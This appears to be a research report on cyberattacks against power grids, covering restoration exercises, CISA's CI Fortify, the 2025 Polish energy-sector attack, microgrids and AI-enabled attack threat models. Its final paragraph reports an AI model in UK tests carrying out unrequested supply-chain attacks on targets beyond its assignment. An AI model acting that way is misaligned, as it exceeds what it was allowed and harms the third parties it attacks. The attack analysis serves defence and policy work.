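Ten crews could check all the substations at once, which would cut the total to four and a half hours. But an intruder who can still reach a device could change it after the check, so this works only if crews have isolated the path first. Some checks, such as measuring the voltage beyond a breaker, also have to wait until the power is on. If those take half an hour per substation, they add five hours however many crews there are, for a total of nine and a half.

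Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a failed attempt costs. Suppose that an unchecked restart has a 50% chance of collapsing each time, so crews can expect one failure before they succeed. If a failure sets them back three hours, the unchecked restart takes five and a half hours on average and beats the careful one. If it sets them back a day, because a large steam plant has cooled down or the substation batteries are flat, the average rises to 26.5 hours. Crews might therefore take more risks at the very start, when only a diesel generator and an empty line are at stake, and check more thoroughly before connecting a large power station. (All these times are invented, and an attack that damaged equipment could cost far more than a day.)

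Without the control system, engineers also lose the data they use to predict the effect of the next step. DARPA reports that utilities may then spend weeks building models of the grid by hand from incomplete information. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a prototype that could build such models on an ordinary laptop in seconds or minutes. This software would probably help most in the later stages of a restart, which are harder to plan in advance.

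Waiting for experts also caused delays. In 2018, many of the tools worked only if the researchers who built them came to adjust them. Those researchers were waiting on Long Island and took an hour or two to catch the ferry and reach the right substation. In a real blackout, the wait might be days because so few people would have the necessary skills.

### Later exercises and Liberty Eclipse

DARPA made the exercises larger and tried to reduce this dependence on researchers. By the seventh exercise, in October 2020, the test grid had three utilities that had to feed power to one another. Volunteers from utilities and the National Guard operated the tools themselves for the first time. The pandemic kept many participants away from the island, so the University of Illinois team built a system that let them take part remotely.

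DARPA considered the final exercise proof that the tools could catch threats on the grid. That is a fairly modest result, since catching some threats is much easier than catching nearly all of them with few false alarms. DARPA's account gives no detection rates or restoration times, so it doesn't show whether crews had become faster.

The US Department of Energy has continued the work through its own exercise series, Liberty Eclipse, which included the November 2018 exercise. In October 2023, experts from six utilities tested their plans on a fully energised grid, according to the Department of Energy's *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse*. Idaho National Laboratory now describes Liberty Eclipse as an annual event on Plum Island. International partners took part in the exercise described in the Department of Energy's *Powering Resilience* (2025). The next exercise is due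 this autumn, according to NRECA's *Liberty Eclipse Offers Out-of-the-Box Cybersecurity Training for Co-ops This Fall* (2026).

The emphasis seems to have changed, however. NRECA describes teams under pressure to defend a working grid, whereas the RADICS crews started with a dead one. According to the Department of Energy's *Liberty Eclipse*, the red team also discusses its attacks with participants as they happen. These discussions are a good way to teach people what an attack looks like, and far more utilities will need to detect an intruder than to restart a region. But the exercise shows little about how a utility would cope with an attacker who explained nothing, and the few teams that take part each year are a small share of the industry.

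### CI Fortify

On 5 May 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked operators of all critical infrastructure to plan for conditions much like those on Plum Island. Through its CI Fortify initiative, CISA tells them to assume that in a conflict their telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and attackers "will have some access" to their control networks (quoted in Route Fifty, *CISA unveils CI Fortify to help secure critical infrastructure during conflicts*, 2026). American officials have long warned that Chinese hackers are preparing to sabotage infrastructure if the US and China fight over Taiwan.

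CISA wants operators to be able to isolate their systems, and to recover if isolation fails. Isolation here means cutting data connections, which a utility can do while staying electrically connected to its neighbours. Cybersecurity Dive quotes CISA as asking for plans that allow safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months". CISA wants operators to identify critical customers such as military bases, decide how much service those customers need and work out which equipment can provide it. To prepare for recovery, it wants them to document their systems, back up important files and practise replacing equipment or switching to manual operation.

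Some accounts give the target as three months, a figure from the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), the programme on which CISA modelled its own. Three months looks realistic, given that the Ukrainian companies were still running under constraints nearly eleven weeks after the 2015 attack.

More detailed advice followed on 28 July, when CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with Australia and other partners. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) sets out five stages for an imaginary transmission company. The company would first block remote workers from its control systems, then remote access from its own offices. Third, it would cut all links between its office and control networks, and fourth, it would cut the less important links to other utilities. Finally, it would disconnect the control systems completely. The company should decide in advance what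 would trigger each stage and keep a printed copy of the plan.

Disconnecting in stages lets a utility respond early to a warning without cutting every connection at once. But the last two stages cut it off from the companies it must coordinate a restart with. The agencies warn that isolation will require manual work and interrupt links to other utilities and dispatchers, and they tell operators to work out the consequences with those parties beforehand.

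They also accept that complete physical isolation may be impossible for organisations with widely scattered sites, which include almost all electricity companies. Where control data has to cross a telephone company's network, they recommend strong encryption on dedicated devices. Encryption protects the data from tampering but can't keep the link working if the telephone company loses power. A utility that loses the link has to send people to its substations instead. Staffing 50 substations around the clock takes about 210 people, as calculated for the Ukrainian case, and under CI Fortify a utility might have to do so for months.

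CISA tells operators to assume that an intruder is already inside, so isolation alone is not enough. The recovery half of CI Fortify is at least as important as the isolation half, and it is closer to the work on Plum Island. The agencies expect utilities to compete for suppliers, fuel and incident responders in a crisis, so operators need to be able to begin recovery without outside help.

CI Fortify is voluntary, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to influence regulators, insurers and courts (*CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026). Cost may be a bigger obstacle. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, thinks many companies will refuse to pay for the standby equipment they would need, according to ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook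 for critical infrastructure*. CISA has begun assessing a few operators in a pilot, but the regional offices that will do much of this work have lost staff.

### From 50 breakers to thousands of substations

The Plum Island grid was about the size of one short cranking path, so the exercises are reasonably good evidence about how to restore one. They showed that crews can build a power island while under attack, using physical measurements where they distrust their screens, but can also lose it after days of work. The exercises are less informative about the electrical difficulties of a large restart. The grid's few small generators and 13.2-kilovolt lines do not pose the voltage problems of long transmission lines, and crews did not have to restart a large steam plant.

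The exercises are least informative about how many people a restoration would need. The November 2018 exercise had more than two participants for every breaker, counting the attackers and organisers. In a large region, the main difficulty may be handling all the alarms. The table compares a grid like Plum Island's with a region of 2,500 substations that have 20 devices each. It assumes that a check catches 95% of compromised devices and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that the attacker has compromised 10% of the devices on the small grid and 1% across the region.

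| | Small test grid | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Devices to check | 50 | 50,000 |
| Compromised devices | 5 | 500 |
| Caught by the check | 4.75 | 475 |
| Missed | 0.25 | 25 |
| False alarms | 2.25 | 2,475 |

Most alarms on the test grid are real, but about five out of six in the region are false because there are so many more clean devices to misjudge. If each alarm takes a team of specialists a day to resolve and the region has 50 teams, resolving every alarm takes 59 days. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would cut that to about two weeks. The percentages are invented, but they show why a tool that performs well with 50 breakers might overwhelm a region's experts.

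Utilities could start restoring power before finishing all these checks. They could concentrate on a few cranking paths, supply the most important customers from those and leave suspect devices disconnected or under manual operation. The number of specialist teams would then limit how many islands could grow at once, while AI agents might let attackers interfere with many restarts at the same time. The 25 compromised devices that the checks missed would remain a danger as the islands grew and joined, so utilities would have good reason to keep the islands' data networks separate even after connecting their power lines.

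## Poland 2025: microgrids and small generators as protection and as targets

The crews on Plum Island had to build their power islands after the blackout. With a microgrid, engineers do most of this work in advance, so a hospital or town centre can keep its power when the surrounding region loses it. Solar panels, batteries and small heat-and-power plants make microgrids easier to build, but they also give attackers many more sites to break into, most of them unstaffed. On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 small generating sites in Poland. Nobody seems to have lost electricity or heat, but the attack showed how much small sites can have in common.

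### What the attackers damaged

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, lists the targets as at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power (CHP) plant, which generates electricity and uses the leftover heat to warm the homes of nearly half a million customers. The attack came during frost and snowstorms. CERT Polska compares the attack to arson because the attackers asked for no ransom and wanted only to destroy.

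At the wind and solar farms, the attackers targeted the substation that connects each farm to the local grid. The grid company monitors and controls each of these unstaffed substations through a remote terminal unit, a small computer that sends readings and carries out commands. The attackers ruined many of these units by corrupting their software or deleting their files. They also erased some of the computers technicians use to view the substations and reset communication devices, making them unreachable, apparently to slow the repair.

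The farms kept generating power, but the grid companies lost contact with them. CISA wrote in a February 2026 notice, quoted by CyberScoop, that "the system operator could not control or monitor them by their intended design". CISA also warned that an attacker can permanently damage devices that do not verify new software. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, CISA advised operators who cannot update such devices soon to plan for losing them.

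In two cases the attackers also disabled protective relays. Slowik thinks the Kyiv attackers intended something similar on a larger scale in 2016. A farm that keeps generating with a disabled relay has less protection against short circuits, which snow and wind were likely to cause that week.

The large CHP plant was better defended. Intruders had been exploring its network since at least March 2025, though CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people who attacked it in December. On 29 December, data-erasing malware started on more than 100 machines, but security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped it. The attackers tried a modified version that day, which also failed, but they did overwrite parts of some server disks.

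### Why there was no blackout

Wind turbines and solar inverters have their own controls and do not need constant instructions from the grid company. Destroying the remote terminal units therefore cut off supervision without stopping generation. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too, but it cites analyses that found the Polish power system would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

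A rough calculation supports this. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* relays an estimate that the affected capacity was about 1.2 GW, or 5% of Poland's output. Poland belongs to the continental European grid. If that grid has 500,000 MVA of generators running and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the swing equation shows that frequency would initially fall by 50 × 1,200 / (2 × 4 × 500,000) = 0.015 Hz per second. At that rate, it would take more than half a minute to drop by 0.5 Hz, and governors across Europe would respond long before then.

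If Poland's grid had been running as an island with 24,000 MVA of generators, the same loss would have made frequency fall by about 0.3 Hz per second, or half a hertz in 1.6 seconds. The operator might have had to disconnect customers to prevent a collapse. Separating from neighbouring grids is therefore a poor response to an attack on many small generators, unless those grids are in worse condition.

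Polish politicians gave conflicting accounts of the danger. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that a senior minister thought the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. That number matches the large CHP plant's heating customers, so the minister may have meant a loss of heating. If so, both could be right, because the grid can easily replace one plant's electricity, while a city's heating network often has no substitute for its main plant. Measuring the damage in person-hours without power would leave out people who lost only their heating.

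### From a wind farm to a heating plant

In August 2026, CERT Polska disclosed that the attackers had also hit a smaller CHP plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they reached the plant through one of the wind farms. The farm's substation had a router on a private mobile network that the local grid company used to communicate with generators. The network was configured to let any device on it contact any other, including a CHP plant controller that still had its factory password.

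The grid company required data between the substation and its own network to pass through a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a small site to break into the control room. The wind farm complied, but no rule covered the router's administration page. That page remained connected to the farm's ordinary network, which gave the attackers a way in.

The attackers spent a week studying the plant's equipment. At about 7 a.m. on 29 December, they stopped the controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff started the recovery at about 7:30. They reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded backups of the control programs, and customers lost neither heat nor power. The attackers remained in the network until after 10 a.m., so staff were doing, on a small scale, what the Plum Island crews had practised.

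Staff did not know that attackers had broken into the plant's systems, and at first they blamed the shutdown on contractors who were doing maintenance that week. Resetting the controllers got the turbine running sooner but also deleted the logs, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened. The reset was the right choice for the people of that town, but it would be harder to make after a wider attack, because staff at other plants might have learned from the deleted logs how the attackers were getting in.

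### Who did it

CERT Polska found that the servers and routers behind the main attack largely overlapped with those used by a hacking group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. In July 2026, the UK and the EU formally blamed the attack on Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026).

ESET instead has medium confidence that the data-erasing malware at the large CHP plant came from Sandworm, the military intelligence unit behind the Ukrainian attacks. Dragos, with moderate confidence, blames a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm. ESET's reasons include the malware's similarities to malware from a Ukrainian case and the way the attackers spread it through the company. CERT Polska considers the similarities too general to establish who was responsible.

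These findings conflict less than they seem to. ESET attributes only the malware. It could not see how the attackers first got in, and it suggests that another group may have prepared the access and handed it over. CERT Polska has not ruled out that Sandworm took part. The governments may have secret evidence that settles the question.

If the FSB group was responsible, this was its first publicly described destructive attack, according to CERT Polska. In that case, a utility that finds the group in its network can no longer assume the group is only spying.

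### How a microgrid separates, runs and rejoins

Most wind and solar farms shut down when the grid does, so having small generators is not enough to keep the power on. To turn solar panels and batteries into a microgrid, engineers have to add a way to disconnect from the grid and equipment that can set the frequency.

A microgrid usually connects to the grid at a single switch. A relay there measures voltage and frequency, and opens the switch if either stays outside set limits for too long. A very sensitive relay disconnects the microgrid whenever lightning strikes a nearby line, while a slow one may let the failing grid shut down the microgrid's own generators before the switch opens. The switch must open before the microgrid supplies its customers alone, because otherwise the microgrid would also energise the dead lines outside and could electrocute a repair crew.

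Once the switch is open, at least one source has to set the frequency. This may be a diesel generator or a battery with a grid-forming inverter. If there are several, they need to share the work, and the usual method is called droop control. Each source lowers its frequency slightly as its output rises:

f = f₀ × (1 − k × P/R)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, P is the source's output, R is its rated output and k is a small constant, such as 1%. Sources on the same wires must run at the same frequency, so those with equal k settle at the same P/R. If batteries rated at 500 kW and 1,000 kW together supply 600 kW of demand, each runs at 40% of its rating, or 200 kW and 400 kW, and the frequency settles at 59.76 Hz.

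The batteries can share the load without a data link because each can measure the frequency itself. An intruder who cuts or corrupts the microgrid's communications therefore can't easily stop them from doing so, although one who changes the settings inside an inverter can. Many microgrids also have a central controller that corrects the frequency, monitors the batteries' charge and selects which customers to disconnect. The controller makes the microgrid more efficient, but it is also another computer that needs protection.

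Some microgrids switch to local power so fast that the lights barely flicker. Others lose power briefly and restart from a battery or generator, which is a small black start. If demand exceeds local supply, the microgrid has to shed load like any other island. A hospital, for example, might keep its operating theatres and laboratories running and turn off most of its air conditioning.

The microgrid reconnects only after the outside grid has been steady for some minutes. Its controller then synchronises it with the grid and closes the switch. During a black start, the operator may want the microgrid to wait longer, because a weak new island cannot always take on another block of demand. A microgrid with power to spare could rejoin early and help.

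### What microgrids have kept running

After the earthquake in Japan on 11 March 2011, part of Sendai had no grid power for two to three days. A microgrid at Tohoku Fukushi University served a hospital and a care home. The earthquake stopped its gas engines, so batteries and solar panels supplied the most sensitive equipment until staff restarted the engines the next day. The engines then supplied most of the site until the grid returned. They could do so because the gas pipeline had survived, whereas the same design might have run out of gas in Texas in 2021.

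Puerto Rico had a much longer outage after Hurricane Maria blacked out the whole island on 20 September 2017. The last customers waited nearly a year for power. Casa Pueblo, a community centre in the mountain town of Adjuntas, kept its lights on with its own solar panels and batteries. Neighbours came to charge phones and use medical equipment while much of the town waited months for the grid. The centre was closer to a single well-equipped building than to a full microgrid, but it needed no fuel deliveries, which was a great advantage when landslides had blocked the roads.

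Neither site would have changed the total person-hours without power by much. If a hospital with 1,000 patients and staff keeps its power for three days while a city of a million is dark, it avoids 72,000 of 72 million person-hours, or 0.1%. But this measure understates the microgrid's value, because an hour without power is far more dangerous in intensive care than in an office.

### Are there enough of them?

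Stockton counts about 700 microgrids in the United States and 148,000 public water systems. If each microgrid supplied one water system, they would cover less than 0.5% of the systems. He puts the average cost of microgrids at $2.1 million to $4 million per megawatt. If each water system needed half a megawatt, equipping all of them would take 74,000 MW and cost $155 billion to $296 billion, not including microgrids for hospitals, telephone exchanges or fuel depots.

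The obvious reply is that nobody needs to equip all of them. Most public water systems are tiny, and a few thousand large ones serve most of the population. If 4,500 large systems needed 2 MW each, the bill would be about $19–36 billion. That is a lot of money, but a rich country could spend it over ten years without much trouble. (The half-megawatt and two-megawatt sizes are invented, and a big city's pumps need far more.)

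Fuel would be harder to arrange. Many microgrids rely on diesel, and Stockton points out that their stocks often last only days. A 2 MW diesel generator at full output burns roughly 12,000 litres a day, so 4,500 of them would need 1,800 deliveries a day from 30,000-litre tankers, during a blackout in which refineries, pipelines and filling stations may have no power either. Three days of diesel would run out early in the weeks-long restart that Stockton expects for a whole American interconnection.

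Solar panels and batteries can make the fuel last longer, and in a sunny place they may replace it. They help less in a northern winter, when panels produce little and heating demand is high. A sensible design might cut demand to the minimum and run the diesel generator for only a few hours a day to recharge the batteries, which could make three days of fuel last a week or two.

Stockton's main objection, which would remain even if fuel were plentiful, is that the most critical sites depend on services outside their microgrids. A hospital with uninterrupted power still needs running water, drains, oxygen deliveries and staff who can get to work. Its water company needs treatment chemicals, and the chemical plant needs electricity. Each supplier that planners add to the list of critical sites has suppliers of its own, so the list keeps growing. This is one reason he prefers planned islands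 that cover several states and contain most of these suppliers.

The objection is strong against microgrids as a substitute for the grid, but weaker against using them for a few days while the grid is restored. A hospital with a water tank, stored oxygen and staff who live nearby may manage for several days, even if it could not manage for a month. If microgrids last that long, operators can restart the grid slowly, checking relays and controllers before reconnecting them, and fewer people will die in the meantime.

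### Many sites with the same weakness

Spreading generation across many sites protects against an attacker who has to break into each one separately. If each attempted break-in has a 50% chance of success, the expected loss is 600 MW whether the target is one 1,200 MW power station or 30 farms of 40 MW. But the attacker has a 50% chance of stopping all 1,200 MW at the single station, and less than one chance in a billion of stopping all 30 farms if the attempts are independent. If one flaw works at every farm, the chance of losing all 30 rises to the chance that the flaw works, and the farms are no safer than the power station.

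The Polish farms were much closer to the second case. CERT Polska found the same brand of firewall at every affected site, and each firewall let users log in from the internet with only a password. Many devices behind the firewalls still had their factory passwords. CERT Polska also learned that companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at several facilities, so one stolen password may give access to many of them.

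Dragos explains why small sites tend to be like this. Their owners work with tight margins and spend little on security. Many sites are too small to fall under rules designed for large power stations. Owners need remote access because they can't afford to keep staff at each site, and installers save time by giving every site the same configuration. An attacker who learns how to disable one site can repeat the attack at others with little extra work.

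Small differences in configuration limited the damage in Poland. Where someone had changed the default password on a substation computer, the attackers failed to get in and the computer survived. At the smaller CHP plant, they could not connect to some of the motor drives, probably because they had guessed the wrong settings. The attackers automated much of the damage, but rather crudely. When their program failed at one device, it did not go on to the next ones in the same part of the network.

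A capable AI could weaken this kind of protection. It could work out why an attempt had failed, look up the device and try something else, at hundreds of sites at once. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote much of the program that erased files at the manufacturing company in the Polish attack. The program used a method that looked faster than overwriting whole files but was much slower in practice.

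Dispersal would also protect the grid less if attackers reached more sites. The continental European grid keeps about 3,000 MW of fast reserve for the sudden loss of generation, which equals the full output of about 75 farms of 40 MW each. Losing more than that would not necessarily cause a blackout, but it would use up the margin that made the loss of 30 farms harmless. Wind and solar farms rarely all run at full output together, so an attacker would need more farms or a very windy, sunny day.

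Buying from many manufacturers is one remedy, but it is expensive because utilities would need more kinds of spare parts and technicians would have to learn more systems. Uniformity also helps defenders, since one update can fix every device and one spare fits anywhere. A sensible first step is therefore to introduce differences that cost almost nothing, such as a separate password for each site, and to limit which sites can contact each other. The private mobile network in Poland connected a wind farm to a heating plant that had no need to communicate with it, and CERT Polska recommends blocking such connections.

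### False forecasts during a restart

A microgrid may also fail because its operators trust a false demand forecast. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting*, simulated an attack on the forecasts that operators might use to plan a restart. AI models increasingly make these forecasts, partly from weather data that a utility gets from outside companies. An attacker might alter that data without entering the utility's network.

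The researchers used a standard computer model of a local grid with 123 connection points. After a blackout, faults divide it into four microgrids, and each restores power to its customers in up to four stages. At every stage, planning software chooses which switches to close and how much each inverter should produce, so that supply matches forecast demand. The researchers falsified a few of the weather readings behind the forecasts for seven connection points and checked whether the resulting plan would work with the true demand.

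| Microgrid | Fewest altered readings that caused failure | Stage that failed | Share of demand not restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None found | None | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 of 4 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 of 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 of 4 | 81.0% |

Which readings were altered mattered more than how many. A standard method that altered 72 readings did about as much harm to microgrids 2 and 4 as the researchers' method did, and it left microgrid 3 unharmed. The researchers' method first found the few readings that most affected the forecast. This required only the ability to send the forecasting model many requests and compare the answers, without inside knowledge of the model.

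Very small errors caused these failures. In a run with eight altered readings, microgrid 4 failed because actual demand was 2,844 kW instead of the planned 2,822 kW, a difference of less than 1%. The other two failed because of errors of 9 kW and 6 kW. Most inverters in the model must produce exactly their planned output, so the grid-forming unit must make up the whole difference. To protect the frequency, the model also limits how much that unit may change its output between stages. This limit does not apply in the first stage, where microgrid 4 withstood an error of 21 kW.

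An error of under 1% would be excellent for an ordinary forecast, and demand just after a blackout is especially hard to predict because of cold load pickup. A real operator who left as little margin as this plan did would often fail even without an attacker. Chao and colleagues assume that forecasts are accurate until someone tampers with them, and they count a stage as failed when their model finds no solution that meets every limit. A real microgrid 22 kW short might run at a slightly lower frequency or disconnect one more building.

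The simulation is therefore better evidence about how to plan a restart than about how likely an attack is to succeed. The researchers suggest letting the other inverters carry more of the demand in the early stages, so the grid-forming unit keeps more room to adjust later. Operators could also measure actual demand after each stage and correct the plan before closing the next switch. False weather data would then do much less harm, unless the attackers had also falsified the meter readings.

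## What an AI attacker would need to black out 100 million people

The hackers in Poland reached more than 30 generating sites, and nobody lost power. Matthew van der Merwe of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, examined how much more an attacker would have to do to cause a national disaster. His July 2026 paper, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, starts from $100 billion in economic damage and estimates that causing this much would require blacking out about 100 million people for roughly a week.

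### The size of the blackout

If 100 million people each lost power for 168 hours, they would lose 16.8 billion person-hours of electricity in total. That is about 37 times the estimate for the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, and about 5,000 times the upper estimate for the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. GovAI says its scenario is four orders of magnitude larger than the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid.

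The scenario implies a cost of about $6 per person-hour, much lower than an older, better-known estimate. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's described a cyberattack that would leave 93 million people in the eastern United States without power. Fortune (2015) reported that the outage would last about four days and cost $243 billion, or about $27 per person-hour. In a worse version, hackers disable twice as many generators and the cost rises to $1 trillion. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a forum post that tried to build on the Lloyd's scenario, found few other detailed and rigorous public sources on the subject.

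If a blackout costs $27 per person-hour, an attacker could cause $100 billion in damage by blacking out 100 million people for about a day and a half, rather than a week. The two studies may differ because they count different knock-on losses, such as those of factories waiting for parts. The shorter blackout would be much easier to cause, so the difficulty of "a $100 billion attack" depends on which estimate is used.

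The cost also depends on how people behave. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) uses evidence from hurricanes to question the common fear that a blackout caused by hackers would lead to riots and looting. Hurricanes are a sensible comparison for the first few days, but a weaker one for a week-long blackout of 100 million people, because after a hurricane neighbouring states still have power and can send crews and fuel.

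### Breaking equipment or prolonging a collapse

GovAI considers two ways to cause such a blackout. The attacker could physically damage important grid equipment, or trigger a cascade and then keep the grid from recovering.

The attacker would have to break enough transformers, in the right places, that operators could not restore power by rerouting it or installing spares. This is hard to do with software alone. Disabling the relays on 5,000 lines and transformers would break only about ten of them, by the rough calculation for the Kyiv attack.

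An attacker who triggers a cascade needs to do less damage, because the grid's own relays do most of the disconnecting. The difficulty comes when operators start to restore power. If power returns at a steady rate, the average outage lasts half as long as the full restoration, so an average outage of one week requires a restoration that takes two weeks. Spain restored power in less than a day. To stretch that to two weeks, the attacker would have to disrupt one restart after another. Meanwhile, utilities would be cutting data connections and replacing devices, so the attacker would have less access each day.

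If Stockton is right that restarting an entire American interconnection would take weeks, an attacker who caused a complete collapse might cause GovAI's blackout without doing anything more. But a cascade usually stops before it reaches the edge of the interconnection, which leaves neighbouring grids that can help restore power. The Iberian blackout seems a better guide to a partial collapse, and the attacker would have to keep interfering with the restoration.

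### Why the number of targets matters

GovAI finds no single technical step that would stop an attacker on either route. It thinks the main constraint is the ability to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

The hackers who attacked Ukraine in 2015 had months to study three companies. An attack on 100 American targets would involve far more types of equipment. It would also need power engineers to work out which losses the grid would survive, and someone to coordinate the timing. If preparing each target took three specialists six months (invented numbers), 100 targets would take 150 person-years. A large state agency could supply that much labor, but a criminal gang probably could not.

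The table shows how the number of targets affects the chance of success, assuming that the attacker needs 60% of the targets and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of success at each target | Chance of at least 6 out of 10 | Chance of at least 60 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 3% |
| 60% | 63% | 54% |
| 70% | 85% | 99% |

The large attack almost always fails at 50% but almost always works at 70%, where it is more likely to succeed than the small one. A modest improvement in skill could therefore matter much more for a very large attack than for an ordinary one. An AI that made each break-in somewhat more reliable might look unremarkable in tests against single targets and still make the large attack feasible.

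More targets make the attack harder to keep secret. The attacker has to stay hidden in all of them until the chosen day, because a utility that finds an intruder can warn the others. If each intrusion has a 2% chance of being discovered beforehand, there is an 82% chance that ten all stay hidden, but only a 13% chance that a hundred do. One discovery might not ruin the plan, since utilities can be slow to share warnings and slower to act on them. But the attacker can't count on that, so it has a reason to strike early with fewer targets.

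A worm, malware that spreads by itself, would need less coordination. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* programme published a separate risk model for data-damaging worms in the same month. Such a worm might spread through the office computers of many utilities without the attacker studying each one. But erasing office computers does not open breakers, and a worm that opened breakers everywhere would have to work with many kinds of control equipment.

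### Why $10 billion is easier

GovAI judges that attacks causing $10 billion in damage are "qualitatively easier" than $100 billion attacks. At $6 per person-hour, $10 billion corresponds to about 1.7 billion person-hours without power, or 70 million people without power for a day. At the rate implied by Lloyd's, it is about 370 million person-hours, fewer than Spain and Portugal lost in an accidental blackout.

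This suggests why the difference is one of kind. An attacker who aims for $10 billion may only have to trigger a cascade, and can then leave the rest to the relays and the slowness of a normal restart. There is no need to break transformers or to fight the restoration crews for two weeks. (That is an inference from the arithmetic, and the costs are unlikely to scale so neatly.)

A simulation of attacks on British grid batteries gave a similar result. Batteries International reports that an attacker who compromised about 400 battery installations, or 29% of national capacity, could black out the whole country of 67 million people. The blackout would cost £2–10 billion. At $6 per person-hour, that implies an outage of roughly 7 to 34 hours for everyone, about as long as one would expect a cascading blackout to last if nobody prolonged it. The attacker might need far fewer than 400 separate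 break-ins, because many of the sites may share a manufacturer or maintenance company, just as the Polish wind and solar farms had the same firewalls.

AI companies use lists of dangerous capabilities to decide when to adopt costly safeguards, and GovAI thinks the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for adopting them. An AI that let unskilled people black out 100 million others would probably already be causing worse trouble in other fields, and the most capable states may not need AI's help. A $10 billion threshold looks more useful, because a company that waited for evidence that AI could enable the larger attack could miss the point at which the smaller one became easy.

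### Two models of sabotage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on how much AI helps attackers. They modelled nine types of cyberattack and estimated the expected loss from each:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

For ransomware attacks on small companies, for example, they assume that ten groups would each make 200 attempts a year without AI. If each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success and each successful attack does about $0.8 million in damage, the annual loss is $102 million.

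An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the model multiplies the chances for each step. Small improvements add up quickly. If an attack has seven steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works 21% of the time. Raising each step to 90% more than doubles that, to 48%. (The seven steps and both percentages are invented.)

Two of the nine models concern sabotage of critical infrastructure, with an American electricity company as the typical target. In both, the attacker is at the second-highest of five capability levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

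| | Smaller utility | Larger utility |
|---|---|---|
| Customers served | About 500,000 | 7–9 million |
| Annual revenue | $1–2 billion | $20–25 billion |
| Customers who lose power | Tens of thousands | About 1 million |
| Extent | Several counties, for hours to days | About 30 substations in three grid regions |
| Limit the attacker observes | No full-scale retaliation | No "unequivocal retaliation" |

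Even the larger attack falls far short of GovAI's scenario. At 2.5 people per customer, it would cut off 2.5 million people. If they all went without power for a day, the total would be 60 million person-hours, less than 0.4% of GovAI's 16.8 billion. Reaching 100 million people by the same method would take 40 times as many substations, or about 1,200, so GovAI's attacker has to rely on a cascade or on broken equipment.

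The modelled attack would probably not cause a cascade by itself. It removes 3–5 gigawatts of demand, which leaves the grid with too much generation. In an interconnection with 500,000 MVA of generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, losing 5,000 MW of demand makes frequency rise at first by 60 × 5,000 / (2 × 4 × 500,000) = 0.075 Hz per second. At that rate, the governors have several seconds to respond before frequency has risen by half a hertz. Voltage could be a bigger problem, as it was in Spain.

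Murray and colleagues compared attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers with an AI that can solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. The simulated experts thought the 2025 AI could not yet meaningfully help with sophisticated break-ins at large infrastructure, but that an AI that had mastered the benchmarks probably could. With that more capable AI, more attackers go after large targets relative to small ones, but the number of successful attacks a year still rises less for large targets than for small ones.

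These results are fairly weak evidence, because AI supplied most of the estimates. The researchers had a language model play five different security experts, and one human expert then checked its answers for implausible values. Nine human experts gave full estimates, but only for ransomware attacks on small companies. They expected AI to increase losses much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. If the same bias affects the sabotage models, they understate the danger. The benchmarks also test AI on puzzles and flaws in ordinary software, not on grid equipment. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

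Both models assume that the attacker limits the damage to avoid retaliation, and this assumption is perhaps more informative than the estimates. The larger model's figure of a million customers is therefore partly a guess about what a government would dare to do. An attacker with the same skills and less to fear could aim higher.

### What AI agents have done so far

There is more evidence on AI hackers from simulated networks than from the networks of real companies, and very little from grid equipment.

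The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded in February that AI could automate parts of a cyberattack but not yet a whole one. However, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports on later tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which used a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a software supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs.

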